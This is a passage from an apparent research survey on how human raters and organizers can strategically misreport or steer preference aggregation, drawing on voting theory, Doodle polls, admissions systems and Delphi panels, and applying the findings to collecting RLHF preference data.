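The organizer can also steer raters without saying anything false. In the example with 23 raters, an organizer who favors B could tell only the four raters who rank the options A, B, C that C is winning. If all four then moved B above A, B would win with 28 points to C's 25. The four would be pleased with the result, but the raters who prefer C to B would have had no chance to respond.

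False summaries may also influence raters who never lie, if those raters learn from the majority or conform to it. The evidence for this comes mostly from simulated elections whose designers assumed that polls sway voters. In *Modelling Surveys Effects in Political Competitions* (2017), 900 simulated people influenced each other's voting intentions and saw surveys slanted against the side most of them favored. The surveys strengthened clusters of like-minded voters, reduced the number of non-voters and sometimes reversed the result.

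Even a small distortion may have a large effect. In the simulations of *Electoral surveys influence on the voting processes*, accurate surveys favored the status quo, and once the media had enough influence, a minority could no longer win. The results changed greatly when the minority shifted the published figures in its own favor within the accepted margin of error. An outsider checking one such survey could not tell the shift from chance.

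Polls that nobody has falsified also contain errors, but these tend to cancel out. In *Multi-agent simulation of voter's behaviour* (2021), each poll covered 10% of the simulated population, and when one put the candidates in the wrong order, the next often offset the error. Someone who falsifies every summary in the same direction prevents this correction.

People publish misleading polls during real elections. *Using the SP!CE Framework to Code Influence Campaign Activity on Social Media* (2023) examined Twitter posts about Brazil's 2022 presidential election and found frequent use of unofficial polls that their creators presented as representative. One poll, with 1,813 votes, gave 86.4% to Jair Bolsonaro, who lost the election. The study doesn't measure whether these polls changed any votes.

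### Steering by order

Even without publishing a summary, an organizer can influence honest raters by choosing the order in which they see the options. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou (2026), in *Anchor-proofness in Voting*, study approval voting, where each voter approves as many options as she wants and the option with the most approvals wins. They assume that a voter sees the options one at a time and approves one only if she finds it acceptable and prefers it to every option she has already approved. Earlier options act as anchors, or reference points for judging later ones.

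In their example, five voters find both a and b acceptable, but two prefer a and three prefer b. If each voter sees her favorite first, she approves only that one, and b wins by three votes to two. If everyone sees a first, all five approve it, but only the three who prefer b also approve b. Option a then wins by five votes to three, although nobody has changed her mind or answered dishonestly.

Fioravanti and Terzopoulou call a rule anchor-proof if the order of presentation never affects the winner. They prove that a rule based on approvals is anchor-proof only if it produces the same result whatever the voters approve. Under any other rule, a change in one voter's ballot sometimes changes the result. That voter could have preferences that lead her to cast one ballot under one order of presentation and the other ballot under another. A single voter who is subject to anchoring is therefore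 enough to make such a rule fail.

Under approval voting, the order in which people vote can't change the winner if one option is the favorite of more voters than find any other single option acceptable. Voters always approve their favorite and never approve an option they find unacceptable, so no other option can get as many approvals.

An organizer's influence also depends on what she knows. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou adapt Reijngoud and Endriss's information functions to the person who sets the order in which voters see the options. They prove that if she knows nothing about the voters, no order under approval voting is certain to serve her at least as well as every other order. Simple counts can be enough to give her such an order. If she knows that every voter has the same favorite, and she wants that option to be the only winner, she can show it to everyone first. Voters then approve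 only that option, whereas another order could have produced a tie. An organizer who sees interim results can therefore use them to influence later answers even if the voters never see them.

The result for an uninformed organizer offers limited reassurance, because it rules out only an order that is best in every situation. Under the paper's own assumptions, moving an option to the front never reduces its approvals or increases a rival's, so an organizer who wants that option to win can put it first without knowing anything about the voters.

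The theorem assumes this form of anchoring and doesn't measure how strongly real people show it. It also applies more naturally to raters who judge outputs one at a time than to the usual RLHF task, where a rater sees two replies side by side. A developer who collects scores or approvals can show each rater the options in a different random order, so that no option benefits systematically from coming first. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou accept that randomizing may reduce the effect on average, but note that the order could still decide the result in any single vote.

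## When raters are asked and when results are shown

An organizer who publishes nothing can still reveal interim results through the order and timing of the questions. In *Vote Elicitation*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2002) studied organizers who question voters one at a time and stop once the winner is certain, as the voting center in *Lie on the Fly* does. A voter may then be able to use her place in the queue to work out what others have said. Conitzer and Sandholm object to such leaks because late voters gain an unfair advantage and because untruthful votes can produce a worse winner.

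### What a late turn reveals

Their first example is an approval vote among options a, b and c, with ties broken at random. A truthful voter approves every option worth at least 1/2 to her. Voter i is equally likely to like only a or only c. Voter j is equally likely to like only c or both b and c. Voter k values a at 1, b at 1/4 and c at 0. Everyone knows these odds, but nobody knows what the others actually like.

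Truthful voting is always best for i and j. Voter k should approve a and reject c, so the only lie worth considering is to approve b as well. The table shows what each result is worth to k in the four equally likely cases.

| i approves | j approves | If k approves only a (truth) | If k approves a and b (lie) | k's place in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | c | a wins: 1 | a wins: 1 | Second |
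| a | b and c | a wins: 1 | a and b tie: 5/8 | Second |
| c | c | c wins: 0 | c wins: 0 | Not needed |
| c | b and c | c wins: 0 | b and c tie: 1/8 | Third |

If everyone votes at once, k gets 1/2 on average from the truth and 7/16 from the lie, so she votes truthfully.

An organizer who wants to finish quickly asks i first. If i approves a, the organizer asks k next, whose truthful ballot gives a its second vote and the win. If i approves c, the organizer asks j next, and c wins at that point if j approves only c. The organizer therefore needs a third ballot, from k, only in the last case in the table. With truthful voters, this takes 2.25 ballots on average instead of 3, and no other order is faster.

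If k knows the procedure and learns that she is third, she can work out how both others voted. Voting truthfully would gain her nothing, while approving b would give b an even chance against c, which is worth 1/8 to her. So she lies, even though nobody has shown her a tally. The organizer could prevent this by always asking k first and i second, but this would raise the average number of ballots slightly, to 2.5.

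If k knew only that the organizer was asking her, but not her place in the queue, she could rule out only the case in which the organizer doesn't need her. Voting truthfully would then give her 2/3 on average and lying 7/12, so she would vote truthfully again. Conitzer and Sandholm prove more generally that if a procedure reveals nothing to a voter except that the organizer is asking her, it has the same Bayes-Nash equilibria as an election in which everyone votes at once. In such an equilibrium, no voter can do better by changing her strategy, given the odds and the others' strategies. The equilibria are the same because the voter has no other information to react to, so she must choose one ballot to cast if her turn comes, and her ballot couldn't have changed the winner if it doesn't.

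Conitzer and Sandholm leave open how an organizer could hide a voter's place in the queue, since the voter always knows what time it is. A developer who sends out each batch of questions all at once hides the order within the batch, but raters still know which batch they are in. They learn nothing from this if a contract fixed the number of batches in advance, as in the six weekly deliveries that Lambert describes. But if the developer orders extra batches only while two candidate models are close, raters can infer from an unexpected batch that their answers could decide the result.

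### What the questions reveal

When an organizer asks about one option at a time, the questions can leak information. Conitzer and Sandholm show this with two voters, i and j. Voter i is equally likely to like b and c or a and b. To voter j, a is worth 1, b is worth 3/4 and c is worth nothing, so a truthful j approves a and b.

| i approves | If j approves a and b (truth) | If j approves only a (lie) | First question to j |
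|---|---|---|---|
| b and c | b wins: 3/4 | Three-way tie: 7/12 | Do you approve b? |
| a and b | a and b tie: 7/8 | a wins: 1 | Do you approve a? |
| Average | 13/16 | 19/24 | |

Without any information, *j* does slightly better by telling the truth (0.81 against 0.79). But in one of the fastest procedures, *i* first answers a question about *a*, and that answer determines *j*'s first question. If *j*'s first question is about *a*, she knows that *i* approves *a* and that she can make it the sole winner by falsely rejecting *b*.

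To prevent this, Conitzer and Sandholm propose a "nondivulging" policy, in which a voter's next question depends only on her own earlier answers, though other voters' answers may still determine whether she gets another question. She can then plan all her answers in advance, as if filling in a complete ballot. If she also learns nothing beyond her questions and their order, the equilibria are again the same as when everyone votes at once.

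Such a policy can require more questions, but in this example it doesn't. The organizer can always ask j about b first and c second, and about a only if necessary. The vote still takes four questions if i likes b and c, and five if i likes a and b.

Active learning, in which a developer uses the answers so far to choose the next comparisons, usually reveals something about those answers to raters. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proposes asking about pairs of responses with nearly equal estimated rewards, because answers about those pairs are the most informative. A rater who knows that the developer looks for near-ties can infer that the current estimates for any pair she sees are close. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) also chooses the next pairs based on earlier answers, using a running estimate of each response's quality.

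In ordinary RLHF, a rater would learn little from leaked information about interim results, because most pairs come from new prompts and she can't tell which reply is ahead. This information would be more useful if she saw the same few options repeatedly, as she might when comparing drafts of a rule.

Choosing pairs at random avoids this leak and may sacrifice little performance. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested random against active selection with equal numbers of comparisons. The models were trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Active selection did not consistently improve on random selection.

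### Early answers that shape the summary

Early raters can influence the summary that late raters see and can react to. Suppose nine raters are choosing among three outputs. Three rank them A, B, C from best to worst, four rank them B, A, C, and two rank them C, B, A. In the first round, the developer asks five raters for their first choice: all three A supporters, one B supporter and one C supporter. The developer keeps the two outputs with the most votes, settling ties alphabetically, and then asks all nine raters to choose between those two.

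If everyone is honest, A gets three votes in the first round, and B and C get one each. The developer keeps A and B, and B wins the second round 6 to 3. But if one A supporter names C in the first round, A and C get two votes each and B drops out. A then beats C 7 to 2.

| A supporters who name C in round 1 | Votes for A, B, C | Outputs kept | Result if they are honest in round 2 | Result if they back C again |
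|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 1, 1 | A and B | B wins 6–3 | |
| 1 | 2, 1, 2 | A and C | A wins 7–2 | A wins 6–3 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 3 | A and C | A wins 7–2 | A wins 5–4 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 4 | B and C | B wins 7–2 | C wins 5–4 |

A developer who checks for contradictions might not catch a rater who lies, because the rater can back C in both rounds and still get A. Hiding results during the first round wouldn't stop her either, since she lies before anyone has seen a result. Nobody has a reason to lie in the second round, because it is a majority vote between two outputs, and a false answer can only help the one the rater likes less.

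The lie carries some risk. If all three A supporters tell it, they eliminate their own favorite, and if they then back C to stay consistent, their last choice wins. The lie also depends on an unrepresentative first round, in which three of the five raters support A, compared with three of all nine. If the developer asked all nine for a first choice, B would get at least four votes, and A's supporters could not eliminate B while keeping A.

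Early raters could influence active learning in a similar way. If false answers make C look nearly as good as A, a developer who looks for near-ties will assign later comparisons to A and C. B's score will then depend mainly on a few early answers. This is less drastic than elimination, because the developer can return to B if the estimates change.

Raters may also want to influence which questions they are asked later. *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (2019) studies an analyst who chooses each question to learn the beliefs of one person, who may lie for a better payoff. Its method ensures that the person can gain only a little by lying, and the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the precision required. The guarantee doesn't cover a group of raters competing over the same model.

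Some research assumes that voters plan several steps ahead. In *Stackelberg voting games*, each voter acts strategically, knowing all earlier votes and the preferences of everyone still to vote, and the outcomes can be paradoxical. Cleveland (2026) studies primaries, where a first vote picks the contenders for a second, and proves that finding a voter's best response is NP-complete. Like the other NP-completeness results, this offers little protection against strategic misreporting when there are only a few options, as in the nine-rater example.

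### Answers that people can revise until a deadline

Some of the best field evidence on people manipulating interim results comes from university admissions. *The iterative deferred acceptance mechanism* (Bó and Hakimov, 2022) describes two systems that publish tentative results while students can still change their applications. Under Brazil's 2010 rules, students could choose one college on each of four days. After each day, the system published every college's cutoff, the lowest grade that would get a student in given the current applications. Only the choices standing on the last day counted. In Inner Mongolia, China, cutoffs change in real time, and students can revise their choice as often as they like until the deadline for their grade band.

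Students in these systems face no penalty for early applications, so they can make them purely to mislead others. Bó and Hakimov give an example with three colleges that have one seat each and four students with grades of 100, 200, 300 and 400. The top student prefers college 2, while the other three prefer college 1, then 2, then 3. If each student always applies to her favorite among the colleges that would currently accept her, the student with 300 gets into college 1.

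If the top student applies to college 1 for the first three days, that college's cutoff rises to 400, so the student with 300 applies to college 2 instead. On the last day, the top student switches to college 2, and her accomplice, the student with 100, takes the empty seat at college 1. The top student ends up where she would have been anyway, the accomplice gets a place she could not have won otherwise, and the student with 300 gets none.

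Bó and Hakimov quote a 2014 China News report that fits this pattern. The organization running admissions in Inner Mongolia noticed high-scoring students applying to colleges with low cutoffs, while weaker students, often from the same high school, applied to colleges beyond their reach. Two or three minutes before the deadline, the rankings changed. Officials took this as evidence that schools were using their best students to hold seats for weaker ones. For Brazil, Bó and Hakimov found only an online video explaining the tactic. A few students can be enough to make it work, since the median option in Brazil's January 2016 round had five seats.

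A student can also gain on her own by applying late. Suppose her application would displace a second student, who would displace a third, who would then displace her. If she applies too late for the third student to displace her, she keeps the seat and the third student gets none.

Even without manipulation, tentative results can mislead people. *The Iterative Deferred Acceptance Mechanism* (Bó and Hakimov, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, analyzed the cutoffs for all 25,686 options in Brazil's January 2016 round. More than 10% of the final cutoffs were lower than the last ones students had seen before making their final choices, so some students probably stayed away from programs that would have accepted them. We can't tell from the data how many cutoffs fell because of manipulation, since cutoffs also fall when students sincerely change their minds.

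Bó and Hakimov's remedy is to make students commit to their choices. A student can't leave a college that has tentatively accepted her or reapply to one that has rejected her. Only students without a tentative place choose again. Any application could therefore be a student's last, so one made to mislead others could leave her at a college she likes less. Bó and Hakimov prove that a student does best by choosing her favorite available college at every step, whatever the other students prefer, as long as they also choose their favorites. If the others react to the interim results in some other way, she may still gain by changing what they see.

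Laboratory results support this design. *Iterative Versus Standard Deferred Acceptance* (Bó and Hakimov, 2017) compared it with the standard method, in which students submit one complete ranking. In one version, participants learned only whether a college had tentatively accepted them, and in another they also saw the cutoffs. According to *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026), the step-by-step design more often produced stable outcomes, in which no student loses a seat she would prefer to someone with a lower grade. More participants chose their favorite available college, and the advantage remained when they didn't see the cutoffs. The experiment can't separate the effects of making one choice at a time and getting feedback between choices.

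Preference collection for AI has the same problem if raters can watch a tally and change their answers until a deadline, as participants might when voting on a model's rules. Making each answer final would stop them from casting false early votes and withdrawing them later. It would not stop the lie in the nine-rater example, where a rater can leave her false vote for C unchanged and still get A. Making choices final works better in admissions because a student who makes a false choice may have to accept a seat at that school.

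### Weights that depend on past accuracy

Raters in many rounds may also care about how much their future answers will count. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) models this as a game between a platform and raters. In each round, the platform shows everyone pairs of responses, such as one saying that a road is congested and another that it is clear. Each rater reports the probability that the first response is right. The platform uses a weighted average of the reports to train a language model with DPO. Later it learns the truth and adjusts each rater's weight for the next round. Raters want to maximize their total weight because weight brings influence or pay.

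A careless rule for setting weights rewards exaggeration. Suppose a rater gets a weight of 1 if her report is within 0.2 of the truth (counted as 0 or 1), 0.5 if it is within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. If she is 60% sure that a road is congested and reports 0.6, her expected weight is 0.3. If she reports 0.8 or more, it is 0.6.

Hao and Duan's rule instead reduces each weight in proportion to the rater's squared error:

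new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

Here α sets how quickly weights change. If a rater thinks the first response is right with probability q and reports x, her expected squared error is

q(1 − x)² + (1 − q)x² = (x − q)² + q(1 − q)

This is smallest when x equals q, so she maximizes her expected weight by reporting what she believes.

Hedge, a common alternative, multiplies the old weight by e^(−η × average squared error), where η is the learning rate. Hao and Duan prove that a rater can sometimes do better under this rule by misreporting. With η = 1, a rater who is 70% sure does best by reporting about 81%. The exaggeration is much smaller at low learning rates, and with η = 0.1 her best report is about 71%.

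Hao and Duan judge their rule by its regret, which is the platform's total squared error minus that of the rater who turns out to be the most accurate. With N raters and T rounds, they prove that a suitable α keeps regret below

3 × √(T × ln N / 2)

Average regret per round therefore shrinks toward zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. They prove that if the platform uses the median instead, total regret can grow in proportion to T even when everyone is honest, because the median never gives extra weight to the best rater.

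The guarantee takes a long time to become useful. With five raters, the limit on average regret per round is about 0.60 after 20 rounds and 0.12 after 500. A platform that always answered 50% would have a squared error of only 0.25, so the 20-round limit is a weak guarantee. Hao and Duan give a weekly update as an example of a round, and at that rate 500 rounds would take almost ten years.

The rule also requires the platform to learn the correct answers eventually. For traffic, Hao and Duan suggest using delayed data from nearly 40,000 detectors in California's roads. They prove that if each recorded answer is wrong with probability at most ε, independently of the others and of the raters' reports, then a rater's best report differs from her belief by at most ε, and the limit on average regret rises by at most 2ε.

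No detector can determine whether people should prefer short replies or what a model should say about abortion. If a developer treated the majority's answer as the truth, errors in that answer would depend on the raters' reports. Hao and Duan show that a common statistical method, which estimates the correct answers and the raters' reliability together, gives raters a reason to side with the majority. Reweighting by accuracy is therefore better suited to factual questions, such as whether a stated dose of a medicine is correct.

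Hao and Duan tested their rule by training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to tell whether radio channels were in use. Over 20 rounds, their rule beat the alternatives they tried. The reports came from a dataset recorded with five software-defined radios, so the test doesn't show how people would respond to the weights.

The proof of truthfulness applies to raters who want to maximize their own expected weight, but a rater's influence on the average depends on her share of the total weight. A rater who wants to maximize her expected share may still have a slight incentive to misreport. Hao and Duan acknowledge that extending the proof to raters whose goals depend on how the weights change over time is hard.

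The rule also gives little protection against raters who want a particular model. Such a rater could report accurately for many rounds to build up her weight, then lie in the last round, when losing weight no longer matters to her. In Hao and Duan's simulation with five raters, the most accurate one held more than 90% of the total weight by round 500, so she could have decided the final round's labels almost alone.

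## How people change their ratings after seeing other people's

We know more about when a rater could gain from a false answer than about how often people give one. The best evidence comes from outside AI training, from scheduling polls, paid voting games, and panels of patients and health professionals. People in these settings react to each other's answers. Some try to change the result, while others side with the leading option or want to look cooperative. Some of the changes that look like reactions would have happened even if people hadn't seen each other's answers.

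### Scheduling polls with visible votes

On the website Doodle, an organizer proposes times for a meeting and each invitee marks the ones that suit them. If the organizer picks the time with the most marks, the poll is an approval vote. Respondents can see all earlier responses in an open poll and none in a hidden poll. *Strategic Voting Behavior in Doodle Polls* (Zou, Meir and Parkes, 2015) compared 345,297 open polls with 7,390 hidden ones, all created by US users between July and September 2011. The median poll had five respondents and 12 time slots.

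People approved 53% of the slots on average in open polls and 39% in hidden ones. Their choices also matched earlier responses more closely in open polls. To find out which slots got the extra approvals, the researchers looked at the eleventh person to respond in larger polls. This person was more likely in open polls than in hidden ones to approve slots that nearly all or almost none of the first ten had approved. For slots with four or five approvals, open and hidden polls gave similar results. The researchers had expected people to avoid unpopular slots when they could see earlier responses.

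The same people approved both kinds of slots. The table covers people who responded eleventh and approved a slot that all ten earlier respondents had approved. It shows how often they also approved other slots.

| Earlier approvals of the other slot | Open polls | Hidden polls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 8% | 5% |
| 1 of 10 | 20% | 9% |
| 4 of 10 | 44% | 55% |
| 5 of 10 | 51% | 66% |
| 8 of 10 | 70% | 69% |
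| 9 of 10 | 76% | 76% |

Zou and colleagues explain this with a rule they call social voting. A person approves every time slot that is convenient for her and none that is impossible. She approves a possible but inconvenient slot if it is very popular, because more people can then attend, or very unpopular, because approving it makes her look flexible and the slot is unlikely to win. She leaves out inconvenient slots of middling popularity, because her vote might help one win.

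Only the last part of this rule involves strategic misreporting, because there she tries to influence the result by hiding that she could attend. When she approves a hopeless slot, she is trying to look good to people who can see her name next to her answers.

The researchers simulated open polls by adding approvals to real hidden polls according to this rule, and the results had the same pattern as the real open polls. They also tried a rule from voting theory under which a person approves everything she prefers to the current leader, and approves the leader only if she prefers it to the runner-up. That rule didn't fit because it also raised approval of middling slots. However, the researchers proposed social voting after seeing the pattern, and they set the number of inconvenient slots so that the simulated average would match the real one. The match is therefore weak evidence about people's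 motives. The table is also hard to reconcile with social voting. Someone who has just given a slot its eleventh vote can approve a slot with five at little risk of it winning, yet people in open polls approved such slots less often.

A bigger problem is that organizers chose whether to make their polls open. Zou and colleagues assume that people used both kinds of poll for similar events. They found the same patterns when they compared polls of equal size, but two polls of equal size can still be for very different meetings.

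Their figures for the first person to respond suggest that much of the overall gap has some other cause. She has seen nobody else's answers in either kind of poll, yet she approves roughly 64% of slots in open polls and 44% in hidden ones, which are 20% and 12% more than the average for each kind. She is probably the organizer, so she may not be typical. The number of approvals also falls at a similar rate in both kinds of poll as more people respond, whereas the gap should grow if it came from seeing more votes. The evidence that visible votes influence people therefore rests more on which slots they approve than on how many.

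In an open poll, unlike a hidden one, a person sees others' responses and also makes her own public, as *Approval Voting Behavior in Doodle Polls*, an earlier version of the same study, notes. If a developer showed raters an anonymous tally, they would see others' responses without revealing their own, so they would have less reason to approve options with no chance of winning just for show.

### Voting games with assigned preferences

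Doodle's records don't show which slots people really preferred. In *A Study of Human Behavior in Online Voting*, Tal, Meir and Gal (2015) avoided this problem by assigning preferences to participants recruited in the United States through the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk. In each game, a participant earned 10 cents if her assigned favorite among three candidates won, 5 cents if her second choice won, and nothing if her last choice won. She saw a poll, then voted for one candidate. A computer drew the other votes at random in the poll's proportions, and the candidate with the most votes won. The 134 participants played 2,379 games, each with 103, 1,009 or 10,007 voters.

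A few participants voted almost at random and often chose their least preferred option, which could never benefit them. Others voted for their favorite every time. The largest group adapted their votes to the poll. The table shows how they voted in games with 1,009 voters.

| What the poll showed | Best vote for her payoff | Vote that follows the leader | What participants did |
|---|---|---|---|
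| Favorite leads | Favorite | Favorite | 92% chose their favorite |
| Favorite is second | Favorite | Leader | 70% chose their favorite |
| Favorite is last, second choice leads | Second choice | Second choice | 73% chose their second choice |
| Favorite is last, last choice leads | Second choice | Last choice | 64% chose their second choice |

When participants' favorite was last in the poll and the leader was their last choice, which paid them nothing, most voted for their second choice, as a strategic voter would. But when their favorite was in second place, many switched to the leader, which lowered their expected earnings. This looks like conformity, because the payments were fixed and participants couldn't have learned anything about the candidates from the poll. Tal and colleagues suggest that voting for the leader may also be a default that takes no thought.

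Participants in these games compromised even though a single vote almost never mattered. In one of the researchers' examples with 103 voters, the two leading candidates had about a 0.9% chance of tying, and with more voters the chance was negligible. A rater in a pool of thousands might likewise slant her answers after seeing a tally, despite having almost no influence.

A single vote mattered much more in the researchers' second game, which also more closely resembles rating in rounds. In groups of three, five or seven, everyone began by voting for their favorite. They could see each other's votes and took turns keeping or changing their own. When a change would immediately raise their payoff, the adaptive participants in groups of five made the most profitable change about 60% of the time. When no change would do so, they kept their vote over 90% of the time.

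Between 75% and 89% of the games settled, depending on group size, nearly always at a point where nobody could gain by changing their vote alone. People who always voted for their favorite earned about as much as those who adapted, but switching sometimes helped the group. In games where one candidate would have beaten each rival head to head but another had the most first choices, the head-to-head winner was elected more often.

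Fairstein, Lauz and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling People's Voting Behavior with Poll Information*, collected over 14,000 decisions from 520 more people in the same kind of poll game. They then tested which rule best predicted each person's votes. Their own rule gives each candidate a score and predicts a vote for the highest:

score = (payoff + ε)^α × attainability^(2 − α)

attainability = 1/2 + arctan(β × (poll share − 1/m)) / π

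Here m is the number of candidates, ε is a small constant that prevents payoffs of zero, and β sets how sharply a voter reacts to a lead in the poll. A voter with α = 0 always follows the leader, and one with α = 2 always votes for her favorite. Suppose a voter's favorite is worth 10 cents to her and has 25% in the poll, while her second choice is worth 5 cents and has 40%. With β = 5, the two candidates' attainabilities are 0.37 and 0.60. Her favorite scores higher if α is 1 (3.7 to 3.0), but her second choice scores higher if α is 0.5 (1.05 to 0.72).

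This rule predicted votes better than the other voting rules tested, including one in which people calculate how likely they are to cast the deciding vote. Rules that didn't account for people voting for the candidate leading the poll did much worse. But when the poll ranked the candidates in the reverse of a participant's own order, the new rule mispredicted more than 35% of the votes.

People in these games were assigned simple preferences. RLHF raters bring their own, which may be weaker or less settled, so the percentages probably don't apply to them. But the games show that strategy and conformity can occur in the same group, and probably in the same person.

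### Feedback between rounds in Delphi panels

In a Delphi study, panel members rate a list of items, see an anonymous summary of the ratings, and then rate the items again. Medical researchers use this method to agree on a core set of outcomes that every trial of a treatment should measure. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to developing these sets, describes the feedback as the way to reconcile different views. It adds that a single average for the whole panel hides disagreements between groups such as patients and doctors.

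*Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback* (Brookes, Macefield and colleagues, 2016) tested whether it matters whose ratings people see summarized between rounds. Patients and health professionals, mostly in the UK, rated two sets of outcomes and one set of topics that surgeons should discuss with patients. They scored each item from 1 (not essential) to 9 (absolutely essential). Before the second round, each participant saw their own earlier score and, by random assignment, either a summary of their own group's scores or separate summaries for patients and professionals.

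Participants who saw both groups' scores didn't change more of their ratings, or change them by more, than those in the other condition. In both conditions, people changed their ratings of about half the items, except for professionals in the esophageal surgery trial, who changed more than three quarters. The average change was between 0.76 and 1.67 points.

The kind of feedback affected which items stayed on a group's list. An item stayed if at least 70% of the group scored it 7 or higher and fewer than 15% scored it 3 or lower. Depending on the trial and the group, 3% to 22% of items would have stayed under one kind of feedback but not the other. Patients and professionals also agreed more often on which items to keep or drop if they had seen each other's scores.

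| Type of surgery | Finished round 2 | Agreement after own-group feedback | Agreement after feedback from both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal cancer | 86 patients, 78 professionals | 65% | 74% |
| Breast reconstruction | 190 patients, 69 professionals | 82% | 94% |
| Esophageal cancer | 145 patients, 107 professionals | 65% | 78% |

The esophageal figures are the least reliable, because the researchers calculated agreement over 29 items for own-group feedback but 51 for feedback from both groups. On the 29 items that everyone rated, though, the average gap between patients' and professionals' scores was also smaller after feedback from both groups (0.23 points, compared with 0.40 after own-group feedback).

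*Core outcome set development* (Macefield, Blencowe and colleagues, 2013) had already reported on a trial with the same 185 patients, 126 professionals and 67 items in its first round, so this is apparently the same esophageal trial and not separate evidence. Professionals who saw both groups' scores rated 21 items as important, compared with 16 for those who saw only professionals' scores. Patients who saw both groups' scores rated slightly fewer items as important (18) than those who saw only patients' scores (20).

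It is hard to predict how people will react to others' ratings of a particular item. In the first round of the colorectal trial, patients gave "passing blood" an average of 7 and professionals gave it 5. In the second round, 55% of patients who saw both averages rated it essential, compared with 79% of those who saw only the patients' average. Patients who saw both averages were also less likely to rate the number of lymph nodes removed as essential (56% against 74%), even though professionals had given that item a higher average than patients had (8 against 7). The first result is consistent with patients moving toward the professionals' ratings, but the second is not. The two groups had only 42 and 44 patients, so chance may explain some of these differences.

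Everyone in these trials saw some feedback, so the trials show that the content of a summary matters, but they can't show how ratings would have changed without one. A later trial has the same limitation. Its protocol, *Evaluation of interventions for informed consent for randomised controlled trials (ELICIT)*, describes a plan to randomly assign every participant to one of the same two kinds of feedback.

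In *Choosing outcomes for a core outcome set*, Coulman, Brookes and colleagues (2015) compared ratings before and after feedback in a Delphi study on obesity surgery, with 168 clinicians and 90 patients in the first round. After feedback, the number of items that at least 70% of a group scored 8 or 9 rose from 18 to 36 among clinicians and from 25 to 49 among patients. The study had no comparison group, so the feedback may not have caused the increase. About a quarter of the clinicians also dropped out before the second round. Brookes and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people with minority opinions are more likely to leave, which would make a panel look more united even if nobody changed their mind.

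Panelists may also give in to the majority even when they don't know who is in it. Nasa, Schultz and Battaglini (2026), in *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned?*, warn that anonymity doesn't remove the pressure to agree, and that organizers too readily treat agreement as success. They argue that items on which a panel keeps disagreeing are worth reporting, because such disagreement often shows where the evidence is uncertain.

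Panelists who change their ratings may be learning from each other instead of conforming. To help separate the two, researchers can show panelists other people's reasons without the numbers. Brookes and colleagues describe an experiment in which Meijering and Tobi showed one group only reasons and another group both reasons and summary statistics. Both groups changed their ratings by similar amounts, but panelists who saw only reasons agreed less with each other afterward. So seeing the numbers seems to have brought panelists' ratings closer together in a way that reasons alone did not.

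### Ratings that drift without any feedback

Even if a panel saw nothing between rounds, many of its ratings would move toward the group's average. An unusually high rating is often partly due to random error, so the next rating of the same item will probably be lower. This regression to the mean is easy to mistake for social influence.

Schnuerch, Schnuerch and Gibbons (2015), in *Assessing and correcting for regression toward the mean in deviance-induced social conformity*, measured regression toward the mean in a common type of conformity experiment. They asked 54 female students in Bonn to rate the attractiveness of 180 women's faces from 1 to 6. After each rating, half the students saw an invented group rating up to two points above or below their own. For the other half, the computer generated a group rating in the same way but never displayed it. All the students later rated the faces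 again in a second round they had not expected.

Students who were not shown the group's ratings still moved toward them, because the invented ratings had to fit the scale. If a student had given a face a 6, the group's rating could only be the same or lower, and her own next rating was likely to be lower anyway. Yu and Chen had reported the same effect shortly before, and had questioned whether this type of experiment measured conformity at all.

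Schnuerch and colleagues used the students who saw no feedback to work out how much drift to expect. For every point by which a student's first rating of a face exceeded her own average, her second rating fell by about 0.374 points. They then removed this drift from the ratings of the students who did see feedback:

corrected change = observed change + 0.374 × (first rating − her average first rating)

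If a student first rated a face 2 points above her average and later lowered her rating by 1 point, the expected drift would account for about 0.75 points of the change, leaving about 0.25 points to attribute to the group.

The researchers also gave each student a conformity score, based on the correlation between the group's deviation from her rating and her later change. Correcting for drift lowered the average score from 0.235 to 0.100. Drift therefore explained more than half the apparent conformity, but the remaining effect was clearly above zero. These students had no stake in the group's verdict, so they had no strategic reason to change their ratings.

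Choices between two replies drift in the same way. Suppose every rater picks the long reply 70% of the time, at random, and nobody sees a tally. Out of 100 raters, 30 pick the short reply in the first round. If they answer the same question again, about 21 of those 30 will pick the long one. A developer who tracked only those 30 would think most of them had given in to the majority. But about 21 of the other 70 would have switched to the short reply, so the overall split would still be 70 to 30.

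The developer can avoid this mistake by comparing the overall split in both rounds, or the spread of scores if raters use a scale. Random slips alone don't narrow the spread, because new slips replace the old ones. In the colorectal and esophageal trials, the spread narrowed after either kind of feedback, and narrowed more after feedback from both groups. This narrowing is better evidence of influence than the number of ratings people changed.

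Removing inconsistent raters would reduce random drift, but it can also change the result. When Ghafouri and colleagues excluded highly inconsistent annotators, the majority judgment of whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

Practice can also change ratings. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), annotators labeled 30 dialogues for signs of social influence, spent two weeks labeling about 174 others, and then labeled the first 30 again from scratch. A developer who showed raters a tally halfway through such a project could mistake the effects of practice for those of the tally, unless a comparison group did the same work without seeing the tally.

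### Telling strategy from conformity

A comparison group can show that a summary changed people's answers, but not why. Asking people for their reasons is unlikely to settle the question. Some participants in Fairstein and colleagues' games said they would never vote for their last choice and then did so. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that preference annotators failed to notice when researchers swapped their stated preferences. People who don't notice that an answer has changed can hardly explain why it changed. Their behavior under different conditions is better evidence of why answers change.

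The direction of a change is the simplest clue to whether it was strategic. When the rule averages scores, strategic raters will often exaggerate away from the majority, so if scores spread out after a summary, strategy is the more likely cause. The narrower spread in the two cancer trials suggests that any exaggeration was weaker than learning and conformity combined. Direction is less helpful when people vote for one option, because a strategic compromise can look like conformity. The two are easier to tell apart when a voter switches to the leader even though it is her last choice or her favorite is still in second place, since she then has little strategic reason to switch.

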